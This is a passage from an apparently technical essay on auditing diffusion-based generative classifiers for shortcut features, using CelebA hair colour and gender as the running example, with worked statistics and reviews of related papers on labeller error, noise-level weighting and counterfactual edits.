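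The formula requires $s$ and $f$, which Teo and colleagues measured on real photographs. They then checked the rates on generated faces and judged them close enough. That is fair for attributes near 50%, but small differences in the rates matter more when an attribute is rare. On faces from StyleSwin, another GAN, their labeller classified 4.3% of women as men, against 5.3% on real photographs, and its sensitivity to men was 96.6%, against 98.3%. If 5.7% of a set of blond samples were men, a correction with the real-photograph rates would return 4.6%. Both GANs produce polished faces, and samples from an early checkpoint, with smeared hair and partly formed beards, would probably cause more labelling errors.

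The labeller's error rates can also change between checkpoints. Suppose the true rate stays at 5.7%, but the labeller mistakes 4% of women for men at an early checkpoint and 2% at a late one. The observed rate falls from 9.4% to 7.5%. Applying the late checkpoint's correction to both gives 7.7% and 5.7%, a false decline of 2 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using shared error rates to compare two models could make the better one appear worse with high confidence. One of its grading models distinguished right from wrong biology answers much better for one language model ($s-f$ of 0.38) than for the other (0.09). The bias from sharing error rates grows as $1/(s-f)$, so a gender labeller with $s-f$ near 0.96 would magnify a mismatch in those rates only slightly. But for the CelebA attribute "big lips", the figures that Zhang, Lin and colleagues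 report imply an $s-f$ of about 0.27, which would magnify any mismatch almost fourfold.

The auditor also needs separate error rates for the two classes, because the labeller may have learned the same shortcut the auditor is looking for. A gender labeller trained on CelebA learns from few blond men, so it may label some blond men as women. If it labelled only 80% of blond men correctly, and the auditor corrected for its errors using a figure of 98%, a true rate of 5.7% would be estimated as 4.6%.

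Estimating the error rates adds uncertainty. With 200 hand-labelled women and a false-positive rate of 2%, the standard error of that rate is 1 percentage point, and nearly all of that error carries over to the corrected share of blond men. This is larger than the standard error of 0.7 points from drawing only 1,000 samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to judgments of whether two reviewers made similar points, includes both kinds of uncertainty in its intervals. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new error rates. An auditor would resample the noises instead of the papers.

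The same paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate, because the formula would give a negative value. This would happen about half the time for an early checkpoint that generated no blond men.

When an attribute is rare, checking the flagged samples by hand is simpler than using the formula. Out of 1,000 blond samples, the example labeller would flag about 75 as men, of whom 56 would be men and 19 women, and it would miss about one man. A person can check 75 faces in a few minutes and remove nearly all the error. Checking a random sample of the unflagged faces would show whether the labeller misses more men than expected. The formula saves more work in the non-blond class, where the labeller would flag almost 500.

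Some generated faces cannot be clearly labeled as a man or a woman. Leaving them out, as Roos and colleagues did, biases the measured share of men if the filter rejects more men than women. The auditor can show how much the share depends on these faces by counting them first as all women and then as all men. If 1,000 samples include 55 men and 30 undecidable faces, the share of men is between 5.5% and 8.5%.

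### Clear-cut and graded attributes

Researchers have disagreed about whether diffusion models reproduce the attribute rates of their training data. Perera and Patel (2023) concluded in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* that the models exaggerate imbalances. They trained one model on the 70,000 faces in FFHQ and another on 28,760 FairFace faces labeled "Black" or "White". They then generated as many faces from each model as its training set contained.

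| Training set and attribute | Training (%) | Generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, women | 55.3 | 58 |
| FairFace subset, men | 51.4 | 54 |
| FairFace subset, White | 57.5 | 66 |

With so many samples, chance can't explain these differences. Labelling errors might explain part of them, since Perera and Patel didn't correct for those. The labeller for race was 97% accurate on real photographs, so it would have to do considerably worse on generated ones for its errors to cause a shift of 8.5 points. The paper also reports that fewer generated faces looked older than 50, but the percentages in its text are the same for training and generated faces.

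Perera and Patel also trained models on gender-balanced subsets of FFHQ. The models trained on 300 and 10,000 faces generated the largest excess of women, while the one trained on 1,000 generated more men than women. This irregular pattern looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of dataset size.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found much smaller shifts for most of the attributes that people find easy to judge. They trained diffusion models without labels on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, and generated 10,000 images at every checkpoint. They used the same network to label the generated images and the real validation photographs, then took the absolute difference between each attribute's rates in the two sets. The network's errors largely cancel as long as it makes the same errors on both sets.

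The average shift on CelebA fell to 0.71 points for clear-cut attributes, such as wearing eyeglasses or being male, but only to 3.25 points for graded ones, such as smiling or looking young. On DeepFashion, the figures were 0.98 and 4.73 points, respectively.

Their explanation lies in how a labeller turns a continuous score into a yes or no. If the scores have density $h$, the threshold is $t$, and every score rises by $\delta$, the attribute rate changes by

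$$\int_{t-\delta}^{t}h(s)\,ds$$

When the scores for a graded attribute all rise slightly, only images just below the threshold change category. Suppose the scores form a single bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold in the middle. A rise of 0.1 moves 4% of the images across. If the scores instead form two equal bell curves of the same width, centred 3 units above and below the threshold, the same rise moves about 0.04%. The model may have changed equally little in both cases, but the count changes about a hundred times more in the first.

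This explains the pattern well, though the mathematics covers only a uniform shift of all scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues defined the categories by the density at the threshold, so the labels "clear-cut" and "graded" depend partly on the labeller. When they replaced the labeller with a different network, blond hair, a fringe and five-o'clock shadow moved from clear-cut to graded, while being male stayed clear-cut. In the CelebA audit, the shortcut feature is therefore easier to count than the core feature.

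The same mechanism may explain why Perera and Patel found a shift of 8.5 points for race but less than 3 for gender. Perceived race is a matter of degree in many faces, so more faces probably lie close to the threshold for race than for gender.

For a graded attribute, an auditor can compare the whole distribution of scores, or at least the average, instead of the share above a threshold. The change in the average shows how far the samples have moved without exaggerating shifts near the threshold. Following several checkpoints late in training is also useful. In the CelebA experiment, image quality measures levelled off after about 300,000 training steps, while the attribute rates fluctuated more and the rate for "young" kept changing.

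However, a small shift in overall rates is very weak evidence about the attribute gap. Blond men make up only 0.85% of CelebA's training photographs. If a model stopped generating them and everything else stayed in proportion, the overall share of men would fall by about half a percentage point, which is less than the average shift for clear-cut attributes. An auditor can measure the attribute's rate in each class directly with a class-conditional model, but has to count combinations of gender and hair colour to find the gap in a model trained without labels.

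The choice of labeller also depends on the attribute. A network that Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained for the task averaged 91.7% accuracy across the CelebA attributes. Llama 3.2-Vision, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, averaged 77.4% and scored below 70% on "young". CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, scored 98.7% on gender in Teo and colleagues' test. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also cite a study in which two people nearly always agreed on whether a mouth was slightly open but often disagreed with CelebA's tags. Anyone labelling generated faces by hand should therefore also label some training photographs, to make sure that both counts use the same standard.

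### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Someone has to suspect that gender is a shortcut before they would think to count men in the samples. *Diffusing DeBias* offers a way to find candidate shortcuts, although its main purpose is to train better discriminative classifiers. The researchers trained class-conditional diffusion models on datasets with strong shortcuts and generated 1,000 images per class. Two people then checked each image for the known shortcut, but the paper doesn't report their counts or how often they agreed.

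The caption analysis is more useful for discovery. BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, captioned every generated image without any hint about what to look for. The researchers removed common words such as "the" and counted the rest. For Waterbirds, the most frequent words included "bird" and words for the land or water around it. Words for gender were prominent in the captions for BFFHQ, a dataset of young and old faces, and words for the setting were prominent in the captions for BAR, a dataset of human actions.

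An auditor could treat every word in the captions as an attribute, calculate its rate in each class and rank the words by the difference. Simply listing the most common words in each class would include many that are useless for classification, such as "bird". Captioning some training photographs too would show which differences were already in the data. For a generative text classifier, the auditor can skip captioning and count words directly in the comments generated for "toxic" and "non-toxic".

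A word with a large gap is only a candidate, and someone still has to decide whether it names a core feature or a shortcut. Several words may also reflect the same feature. In CelebA, "lipstick", "makeup" and "woman" would probably all rank high for "blond". Captions can also leave out details such as a slight colour cast, so a general-purpose captioner would be a poor tool for the tissue slides of Camelyon17, where the hospital's staining may be the shortcut.

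*Diffusing DeBias* also uses the samples to find real training images that don't follow the shortcut. The researchers trained a discriminative network on the generated images only, then ran it on the real training set. Because the samples mostly follow the shortcut, the network should misclassify many of the real images that don't. The researchers assigned the misclassified images to the minority groups and the rest to the majority groups, with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ.

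These scores are lower than a program would get by putting every image in the majority, because 95% of the Waterbirds images and 99.5% of the BFFHQ images in the versions used there follow the shortcut. About 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images belong to the minority groups, and the network sorted about 527 images wrongly. Even if it found all 240, they would make up only about 31% of the images it flagged as minority examples. For BFFHQ, that share is at most 11%.

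The flagged images may still be worth examining, since 31% would be six times the minority's share of the Waterbirds training set. The full method's results also suggest that the flagged images carry information. A classifier trained to do well on the groups from a stricter version of this sorting reached 90.8% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training. For an audit, the more informative figures would be the share of minority images that the network finds and the share of its flags that are correct.

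A search over many attributes will always turn up some that differ between the classes by chance. Suppose each of 400 words has a 5% chance of appearing in any caption, whichever the class, and there are 1,000 captions per class. The difference between the classes in how often a word appears has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the largest of the 400 differences would typically be around 3 points by chance alone. That difference would look highly significant if its word were tested as the only one.

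To avoid this, the auditor should use one set of noises to find candidates and a new set to test them. Before generating the new images, the auditor writes down the attributes, the labeller and its threshold, and the checkpoints to compare. Gaps that arose by chance will then tend to disappear, and the search won't have inflated the estimates of real ones. Dividing the significance threshold by 400 would also control false alarms, but the gap measured on the original samples would still tend to be too large. And if somebody noticed something odd while looking through a grid, there is no known number to divide by.

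## What a generated attribute says about the classifier's decisions

An attribute gap of 42.6 points means that the model generates men far less often for "blond" than for "non-blond". It doesn't show that the classifier uses gender to label photographs, because a model can generate an attribute at very different rates for two labels without using it to choose between them. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the generation of a feature "sufficient but not necessary" to show that the classifier uses it, in the last sentence of their appendix on samples. They are right that it isn't necessary, because a classifier can depend on a feature whose link to the label hardly shows in the samples.

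### Shortcuts missing from the samples

The earlier example of the cat photographs rests on a short piece of algebra. Take a generative classifier and mix each of its class distributions with the same unrelated distribution $u(x)$, which ignores the label:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x\mid y)=(1-\lambda)\,u(x)+\lambda\,p(x\mid y)$$

Only a fraction $\lambda$ of the samples now come from the original model. Subtracting one class from the other removes the unrelated part:

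$$p_{\text{mix}}(x\mid\text{blond})-p_{\text{mix}}(x\mid\text{non-blond})=\lambda\,\bigl[p(x\mid\text{blond})-p(x\mid\text{non-blond})\bigr]$$

The difference shrinks but keeps its sign, so the more probable class stays the same for every image, however small $\lambda$ is.

An auditor who saw cats would at least know that something was wrong. If $u(x)$ instead generated ordinary faces, half of them men, and $\lambda=0.01$, men would make up 49.6% of the "blond" samples and 50.0% of the "non-blond" ones. With 1,000 samples per class, the standard error of that gap is 2.2 points, so the auditor would find no link between gender and hair colour. But the classifier would mislabel the same blond men as before.

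The algebra compares $p(x\mid y)$ alone, which is enough only when the classes have equal priors. Li and colleagues' own pseudocode multiplies by $p(y)$, and the difference between the classes then becomes

$$\lambda\,\bigl[p(x\mid\text{b})\,p(\text{b})-p(x\mid\text{n})\,p(\text{n})\bigr]+(1-\lambda)\,u(x)\,\bigl[p(\text{b})-p(\text{n})\bigr]$$

where b and n stand for the two labels. With CelebA's training prior, 15% blond and 85% non-blond, the last term always favours "non-blond". Take a photograph that is 20 times as probable under "blond" as under "non-blond", and suppose $u(x)$ gives it the same probability as "non-blond" does. The original classifier compares $20\times0.15=3$ with $1\times0.85=0.85$ and chooses "blond". After mixing, it compares $1.19\times0.15=0.18$ with $1\times0.85=0.85$ and chooses "non-blond". The cats do no such harm, because a distribution of cat photographs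 gives a human face almost no probability.

Even with equal priors, the classifier's confidence can change. For the same photograph, the probability of "blond" falls from 95% to 54%. An auditor who looked at probabilities as well as labels would notice the drop.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, made the same kind of argument a decade earlier. They mixed 1% of a good model $p$ with 99% of a bad one $q$, such as white noise. Nearly all the samples are then worthless, but the log-probability of a real image falls by at most $\log 100\approx4.61$ nats. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural.) Different models of 32 × 32 images can differ by thousands of nats, so the loss is trivial. Theis and colleagues credit this part to van den Oord and Dambre, and then extend it to classification. The mixture's prediction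 is

$$\alpha\,p(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,q(y\mid x),\qquad \alpha=\sigma\bigl(\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)-\ln 99\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For a real image, the good model's log-probability is so much higher that $\alpha$ is almost 1, and the bad model has hardly any say in the label.

Theis and colleagues' version allows unequal priors and a bad model that is biased toward certain labels, as long as the bad model assigns very little probability to real images. Li and colleagues' version drops that requirement but requires equal priors and an unrelated distribution that does not depend on the label.

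Theis and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, a model that generates excellent samples but estimates probability poorly. It stores the training images and reproduces them with imperceptible noise. If one such model were built for each CelebA class, their samples would reproduce the 42.6-point gap exactly. But a classifier built from these models would give a new face the label of the stored photograph closest to it in pixel values, and which photograph was closest could depend on the position of the head or the colour of the wall. In Theis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, shifting an image by two pixels was enough to change its nearest neighbour.

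Both constructions are artificial, and an ordinary trained network probably resembles neither. They prove that a classifier's samples can differ from what its decisions depend on, but they don't show how large the difference is in practice.

### Attributes that differ between classes but go unused

A generative classifier can generate a feature without using it to classify, so the claim that generating a feature is sufficient is false if taken literally. Suppose 6% of the faces wear glasses under either label, and glasses are unrelated to everything else in the picture. The model regularly generates glasses, but they multiply $p(x\mid\text{blond})$ and $p(x\mid\text{non-blond})$ by the same factor, which cancels when the classifier compares the two.

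Li and colleagues presumably meant features that the model generates more often for one label than for the other. That reading fails too. Let $z$ be the core feature, present in 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0. Let $a$ be another attribute that depends only on $z$, appearing 90% of the time when $z$ is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. For example, $z$ might be hair that looks blond, and $a$ pale eyebrows. The share of samples with $a$ is then

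$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%\quad\text{in class 1},\qquad 0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=18\%\quad\text{in class 0}$$

A gap of 64 points looks like strong evidence that the classifier uses $a$. The probabilities of the four combinations show otherwise.

| Core feature $z$ | Attribute $a$ | Probability in class 1 | Probability in class 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 |
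| Present | Absent | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Absent | Present | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1/9 |
| Absent | Absent | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1/9 |

The classifier's decision depends on the ratio, which changes with $z$ but not with $a$, so the eyebrows add no information when the hair is visible. If a hat covered the hair, the eyebrows would affect the decision, with a ratio of 82 to 18, or about 4.6. Whether an attribute affects the same classifier's decision can therefore vary between photographs.

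*UNMASK* (2026), which deals with shortcuts in text classifiers, defines an attribute as spuriously correlated if its presence changes the probability of a label in the training data. The trained model may rely on only some of these attributes, and finding out which ones takes a separate causal analysis. If the classes are equally common, the presence of $a$ raises the probability of class 1 from 50% to 82%, so $a$ would count as spuriously correlated even though an accurate classifier that has access to $z$ doesn't rely on it.

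Li and colleagues' own toy experiment supports the same conclusion. They write that learning both kinds of feature doesn't mean using them equally, and LDA, the generative method in that experiment, is a good example. If somebody drew samples from the Gaussians that LDA fits with unlimited training data, the shortcut feature would be positive in about 91% of the samples for one label and 9% for the other. This 82-point gap is the same whether the core feature is precise ($\sigma=0.15$) or noisy ($\sigma=0.6$), even though the shortcut can't change the classifier's decision in the first case and nearly cancels the core feature in the second.

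What has to differ between the classes is the attribute given the rest of the image. Write $r$ for everything in the image except $a$. The evidence then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 0)}=\log\frac{p(r\mid 1)}{p(r\mid 0)}+\log\frac{p(a\mid r,1)}{p(a\mid r,0)}$$

Changing $a$ while keeping $r$ the same can affect only the last term. If that term changes, the classifier relies on $a$ for this image. Scoring both versions of the image measures the size of the change.

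The condition also shows that an attribute can affect the classifier's decisions even when it appears equally often in the samples for both labels. Suppose half the photographs in each class have bright lighting. Blond hair looks pale in 95% of photographs under any light, while other hair looks pale in 5% of dim photographs and 40% of bright ones. Pale hair is then 19 times as likely under "blond" as under the other label in dim light, but only 2.4 times as likely in bright light. The lighting changes the evidence by a factor of 8, about as much as a man's face would. A classifier should take account of lighting in this way, so using an attribute isn't always a fault.

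An auditor can use samples to test part of the condition by comparing, across labels, only those with the same core feature. In the eyebrow example, 90% of the blond-looking samples have pale eyebrows under either label, so the gap disappears. In the lighting example, a gap appears because 50% of the pale-haired samples are bright under "blond" and 89% under "non-blond".

For CelebA, this means comparing the share of men among the blond-looking faces generated for each label. The comparison needs many samples because few faces generated for "non-blond" look blond. It also controls only for hair colour, whereas $r$ includes hair length, make-up, background and everything else the auditor hasn't named.

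### How far gender could shift a decision

The CelebA counts give a rough idea of how much evidence gender could carry. If gender were independent of everything else within each class, its contribution to the log-odds of "blond" would be

$$\log\frac{0.057}{0.483}\approx-2.13\ \text{for a man},\qquad \log\frac{0.943}{0.517}\approx+0.60\ \text{for a woman}$$

in nats, calculated from the unrounded shares. Changing a woman into a man, with nothing else different, would lower the score by 2.73 nats. That divides the odds of "blond" by about 15.

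The man and the woman get different labels only if the log-odds from everything other than gender, including the prior, lie between −0.60 and +2.13. This corresponds to a probability of "blond" between 35% and 89% without gender as evidence.

The next table applies this to hair of varying clarity, with gender and hair as the only evidence. In the clearest case, the hair's appearance occurs in 99% of blond images and 1% of non-blond ones, which adds $\log 99\approx4.60$ nats to the log-odds of "blond". The last four columns give the resulting probability of "blond".

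| Hair appearance found in | Evidence (nats) | Man, equal priors | Woman, equal priors | Man, training prior | Woman, training prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of blond, 1% of non-blond | 4.60 | 92% | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| 90% of blond, 10% of non-blond | 2.20 | 52% | 94% | 16% | 74% |
| 70% of blond, 30% of non-blond | 0.85 | 22% | 81% | 5% | 43% |
| Hidden | 0 | 11% | 65% | 2% | 24% |

Unmistakably blond hair outweighs gender under either prior. At 90% and 10%, the evidence from the hair and the man's face almost cancels out, so the training prior is enough for the classifier to label him "non-blond", while it still labels a woman with the same hair "blond".

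Hair does not always outweigh other features, even though it covers many pixels, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat the same information. Once part of the hair is visible, the rest is easy to predict under either label and adds little. How consistently an appearance goes with the tag limits how much evidence the hair can provide. Blondness is a matter of degree, and the people who tagged CelebA had to draw a line somewhere, so many photographs are likely to fall near the middle of the table.

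The assumption of independence is also wrong, and the error could go in either direction. *DDB* (2025), a method for balancing training data with generated images, notes that hair colour in CelebA is correlated with other properties of the hair. Long hair and wavy hair occur at different rates in blond and non-blond images. Long, wavy hair in a photograph already provides some of the evidence that "woman" would have provided, so gender may add less than the calculation suggests.

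A model can also make the opposite error and count gender more than once. A beard, a heavy jaw and an absence of make-up all point to a man. An exact $p(x\mid y)$ would count this shared information once, but a model that treated the three as independent given the class, as naive Bayes does, could count it three times. The total would be −6.4 nats, more than even the clearest hair in the table could offset. The figure of −2.13 nats is therefore a rough estimate of scale, and the real effect could be smaller or larger.

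### Why the score is not an exact likelihood

All of this arithmetic treats the classifier's score as a true log-probability. A diffusion classifier's score is an average error that only approximates a log-probability, so its decisions can differ from those Bayes' rule would give for the model's own samples.

Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, proved that denoising errors can give the exact probability of an image. Let $\ell=\log\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is high for a nearly clean image and low for a very noisy one. Let $e_y(\ell)$ be the average squared error in predicting the noise at that level with the label $y$. Their result implies

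$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{blond})}{p(x\mid\text{non-blond})}=\frac12\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl[e_{\text{non-blond}}(\ell)-e_{\text{blond}}(\ell)\bigr]\,d\ell$$

provided that the network's predictions are the best possible ones. The integral gives every value of $\ell$ the same weight.

Li and colleagues' classifier spreads its draws evenly over the step number $t$ instead. Kingma and Gao (2023) showed in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* that the error at each $\ell$ is then weighted by the density of draws there. This density depends on the noise schedule, the rule that ties $t$ to the amount of noise. For the widely used cosine schedule, the weight is proportional to $\operatorname{sech}(\ell/2)$, which is 1 when signal and noise are equally strong ($\ell=0$), 0.27 at $\ell=\pm4$ and 0.04 at $\ell=\pm8$. Two networks that made identical predictions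 could therefore classify the same photograph differently just because their schedules differed.

Uneven weights matter when the evidence from two attributes comes from different noise levels. The man whose hair provides 2.20 nats and whose gender provides −2.13 is an example. With exact weights the total is just above zero, so with equal priors the classifier labels him "blond". If the evidence about gender came from noise levels with a weight of 1, and the evidence about hair from levels with a weight of 0.5, the total would fall to about −1.0. His label would then change to "non-blond", even though the network and its samples were the same.

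An auditor shouldn't respond by switching to the exact weights, because the audit concerns the classifier that somebody will use.

The network's errors are another source of mismatch. Kong and colleagues show that an imperfect network's average squared error is the best achievable error plus the squared distance between its prediction and the best one. This extra error can differ between the two labels. The network was trained on 66,874 photographs of men labeled "non-blond" but only 1,387 of men labeled "blond". Its predictions for a man are therefore probably worse with the label "blond", and the extra error counts against that label. A blond man could be misclassified for this reason even if the model generated men at the right rate.

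The size of a region can also matter. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar et al., 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 2, used as a classifier, with OpenCLIP, which matches images with captions directly. The first test used pictures of several objects, with a wrong caption that changed one of them. The diffusion classifier rejected the wrong caption 95.3% of the time when it changed the largest object, but only 58.5% of the time when it changed a smaller one. OpenCLIP's rate fell less, from 99.7% to 76.8%.

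Then they altered the backgrounds of photographs from 20 ImageNet classes:

| Background | Diffusion classifier (%) | OpenCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Altered colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Altered texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| Removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

Part of the diffusion classifier's drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar pictures rather than misleading backgrounds, since its accuracy also fell by 10 points on pictures with no background.

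Fathi and colleagues explain both results by saying that the classifier adds up its error over the whole image, so large regions dominate the total. They support this with maps in which most of the error lies on the background. The explanation is incomplete. The exact formula also adds up error over the whole image, and any error that is equal under both labels cancels, so a region affects the decision only if changing the label changes the error there.

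Small mistakes can add up over a large region. The CelebA model works on a grid of 1,024 cells. If the background filled 700 of them and the label wrongly shifted each cell's contribution by 0.005 nats, the total would be 3.5 nats, more than the entire effect of changing gender. So a background attribute and an earring could have the same gap in the samples but affect the score very differently.

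### Attributes settled at different noise levels

Sampling and scoring use the network's predictions at each noise level for different purposes. A sampler starts with pure noise and has to settle the broad features of the image before the details. *Latent Abstractions in Generative Diffusion Models* (Franzese, Martini et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason for this order. While a global feature is uncertain, information about a local feature that depends on it does little to help predict the image.

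Some evidence suggests where gender falls in this order. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) reports experiments that altered the internal state of face generators at various noise levels. Interventions at 50% to 60% of the maximum step number changed gender and age, while those at 30% to 40% changed make-up, face shape and colours. In Stable Diffusion, gender changed at 70% to 80%.

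Once the early sampling steps have determined that the image will show a woman, the remaining steps fill in a woman's face. The share of men among the "blond" samples therefore depends mainly on the network's predictions at high noise levels, before the gender is determined.

A classifier starts from a finished photograph and adds noise to it. At high noise levels, the network has to guess at the face, as it does during sampling, and the label can influence the guess. At low noise levels, the person's gender is already plainly visible in the noisy copy, and the network predicts details such as strands of hair. Mistakes in these details can change the classifier's decision, but they can't change how often the sampler produces men. Mistakes at high noise levels can badly distort the attribute rates in generated samples while making up only a modest part of the classifier's score.

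The mixture of faces and cats is an extreme case of the same mismatch. Whether a sample becomes a face or a cat is determined near the start of sampling, when the array is almost all noise, and 99 times in 100 it becomes a cat. A noisy copy of a real photograph of a face still shows a face at most noise levels, so at those levels the network's predictions come from the part of the mixture that models faces.

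Experiments with pretrained image generators confirm that the noise levels used for scoring can change a classifier's decisions even when the network stays the same. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) used three versions of Stable Diffusion to match images with captions. Version 3 did so poorly on images from version 2 that more than half of the noise levels, used alone, gave an accuracy of zero. Jeong and colleagues then learned new weights for the noise levels from 5% of a dataset, with another 5% for validation. With these weights, version 3 reached 98% on a task that tested which attribute belongs to which object, compared with a baseline of 63%. Sampling doesn't use these weights, so the new ones would not have changed the generated samples.

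Jeong and colleagues also found that each version classified its own images well and those of other versions much less accurately. On some tasks, version 3's accuracy fell by up to 40 points. A classifier should therefore not be judged by its performance on its own samples, which may be unusually easy for it. The difference should be smaller for a model trained and tested on CelebA, although real photographs still contain details that the model never generates.

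It would help to know in advance which noise levels carry evidence about gender and which about hair. *Exploring Diffusion Time-steps for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2024) proves that noise destroys an attribute later if changing that attribute alters the pixels more. *Few-shot Learner Parameterization by Diffusion Time-steps* (2024) uses the same rule to reduce the influence of visually prominent shortcuts, assuming that the features defining a class are finer than the shortcuts.

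That assumption fits bird species photographed against forests and lakes better than it fits hair colour. Turning long dark hair blond changes a large area of the picture, possibly more than changing a woman's face into a man's. By this rule, evidence about hair could survive as much noise as evidence about gender, even though colours were among the finer attributes in the experiments on face generators.

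The order can also depend on how the model represents images. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, measured this order by comparing a network's denoising error with and without a feature as an extra input. Most of the information about a feature enters at the noise level where adding it reduces the error most, after an adjustment for scale. They added an object's class, outline and edges as inputs, in that order. In a model that works directly on pixels, information about the outline entered at higher noise levels than information about the class. In a model built on features from DINOv2, a network trained to recognize visual content, class came first, then outline, then edges. Stable Diffusion's encoder, the kind Li and colleagues used for their main results, didn't produce that clean order.

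A peak's position can also move during training. In a small version of the DINOv2-based model, the peak for class shifted from $\ell=-5.00$ after 20 epochs to $\ell=-3.75$ after 40, and then stayed there. The same weights over noise levels might therefore favour different attributes at an early checkpoint than at the final one. Pan and colleagues caution that their profiles are averages over many images and may not describe any single image.

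Repeating this measurement for gender would require training a network that takes gender as an input. A check that needs no further training uses the errors that the classifier already computes for each photograph, under both labels and at many noise levels. The auditor can average the difference between the two labels' errors over the test set's 180 blond men and plot it against the noise level. If the difference favors "non-blond" mainly at noise levels where the gender of the samples is still undecided, gender is a plausible cause. A difference that arises mainly under light noise would point to finer details, which the attribute rates can't show.

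## Changing one attribute and scoring the image again

To measure how much a classifier relies on gender, an auditor scores a real photograph and a copy in which only the person's gender differs. Making the copy is hard because image editors rarely change only one attribute.

### The reliance formula

For a diffusion classifier, the auditor first draws $K$ pairs of noise $\epsilon_k$ and noise level $t_k$. Write $e_k(x,y)=\lVert\epsilon_k-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k},t_k,y)\rVert^2$ for the squared error on image $x$ with label $y$. The lead of "blond" over "non-blond" is then

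$$\Delta(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[e_k(x,\text{non-blond})-e_k(x,\text{blond})\bigr]$$

With equal priors, the classifier chooses "blond" when $\Delta(x)$ is positive. Its reliance on gender for this photograph is

$$R=\Delta(x_{\text{woman}})-\Delta(x_{\text{man}})$$

where one version is the real photograph and the other is the edit. A positive $R$ means that a woman's face moves the score towards "blond". Subtracting in this order, whichever version is real, lets the auditor average over photographs of men and women without the two directions cancelling. The prior adds the same amount to both leads, so it drops out of $R$, but it still affects which label wins.

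All four scores should use the same $K$ draws. Li and colleagues already share draws between the two labels, and the audit also shares them between the two versions of the photograph. An edit that changes nothing then gives an $R$ of exactly zero. If the second version used new draws, $R$ would not be exactly zero, and photographs near the border between the labels would sometimes change label by chance. The auditor can also calculate the movement separately for each draw. The standard deviation of those values, divided by $\sqrt K$, is the standard error of $R$.

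The same formula works for a text classifier, with exact log-probabilities in place of the errors. The auditor replaces the name of one religion in a comment with the name of another, then scores both versions with both class tokens.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a photograph shows a blond man in the shade, and an editor turns him into a woman. The errors below are invented.

| Version | Error with "blond" | Error with "non-blond" | Lead of "blond" | Decision |
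|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man (real) | 412.6 | 411.9 | −0.7 | Non-blond |
| Woman (edited) | 405.2 | 406.6 | +1.4 | Blond |

The reliance is $1.4-(-0.7)=2.1$, and the decision flips. Both errors also fell by more than 5, perhaps because the editor smoothed the skin and made the picture easier to denoise. Most of that drop cancels out because it affects both labels.

The 2.1 is in units of squared error, so the auditor can't compare it directly with the 2.73 nats calculated from the CelebA counts, but can compare it with the effect of a second edit, such as darkening the man's hair. If that edit moves the lead by 30, gender counts for about 7% as much as hair colour in this photograph, or about half as much if it moves the lead by 4.

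Across a test set, the auditor should report both the average change in the lead and the share of decisions that flip. For example, if five men have leads of −6.0, −1.9, −0.7, +0.5 and +8.0, and editing each man's image raises the lead by 2.1, the average change is 2.1 but only the second and third decisions flip. A classifier with leads further from zero could rely on gender just as much without any of the five decisions flipping.

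Each group needs its own figures, because a flip that corrects the label of a blond man would introduce an error for a non-blond one. With 100 draws, scoring both versions of all 180 blond men in the CelebA test set takes 72,000 passes through the network. If the classifier's decision flipped for 20% of these men, the standard error would be 3 percentage points.

### Switching the label at fixed noise

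The easiest way to make a pair of images is to have the classifier's own network generate a "blond" face and a "non-blond" face from the same starting noise. The pair shows what the model associates with the label, but it can't isolate gender, because the hair also changes, and often the make-up, clothes or background too.

A change of gender within such pairs also adds little information beyond the attribute gap. In a model that copied the CelebA rates exactly, at least 42.6% of starting noises would give a woman for "blond" and a man for "non-blond". The share of these pairs minus the share that change the other way equals the gap, however the model assigns noises to faces. Label switching is more useful for finding which attributes change together. An auditor who expected only gender to change may also notice earrings or a studio backdrop.

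The auditor can start from a real photograph by running the deterministic sampler backwards to recover a starting noise for it, then generating from that noise with an input changed. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, do this with a network that takes sex, age, the direction of the X-ray beam and the presence of fluid around the lungs as separate inputs, so they can change the sex and leave the other three alone. Li and colleagues' network takes only the hair label, so switching its input changes the core feature, which the auditor needs to keep the same.

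### Partly noising a real image

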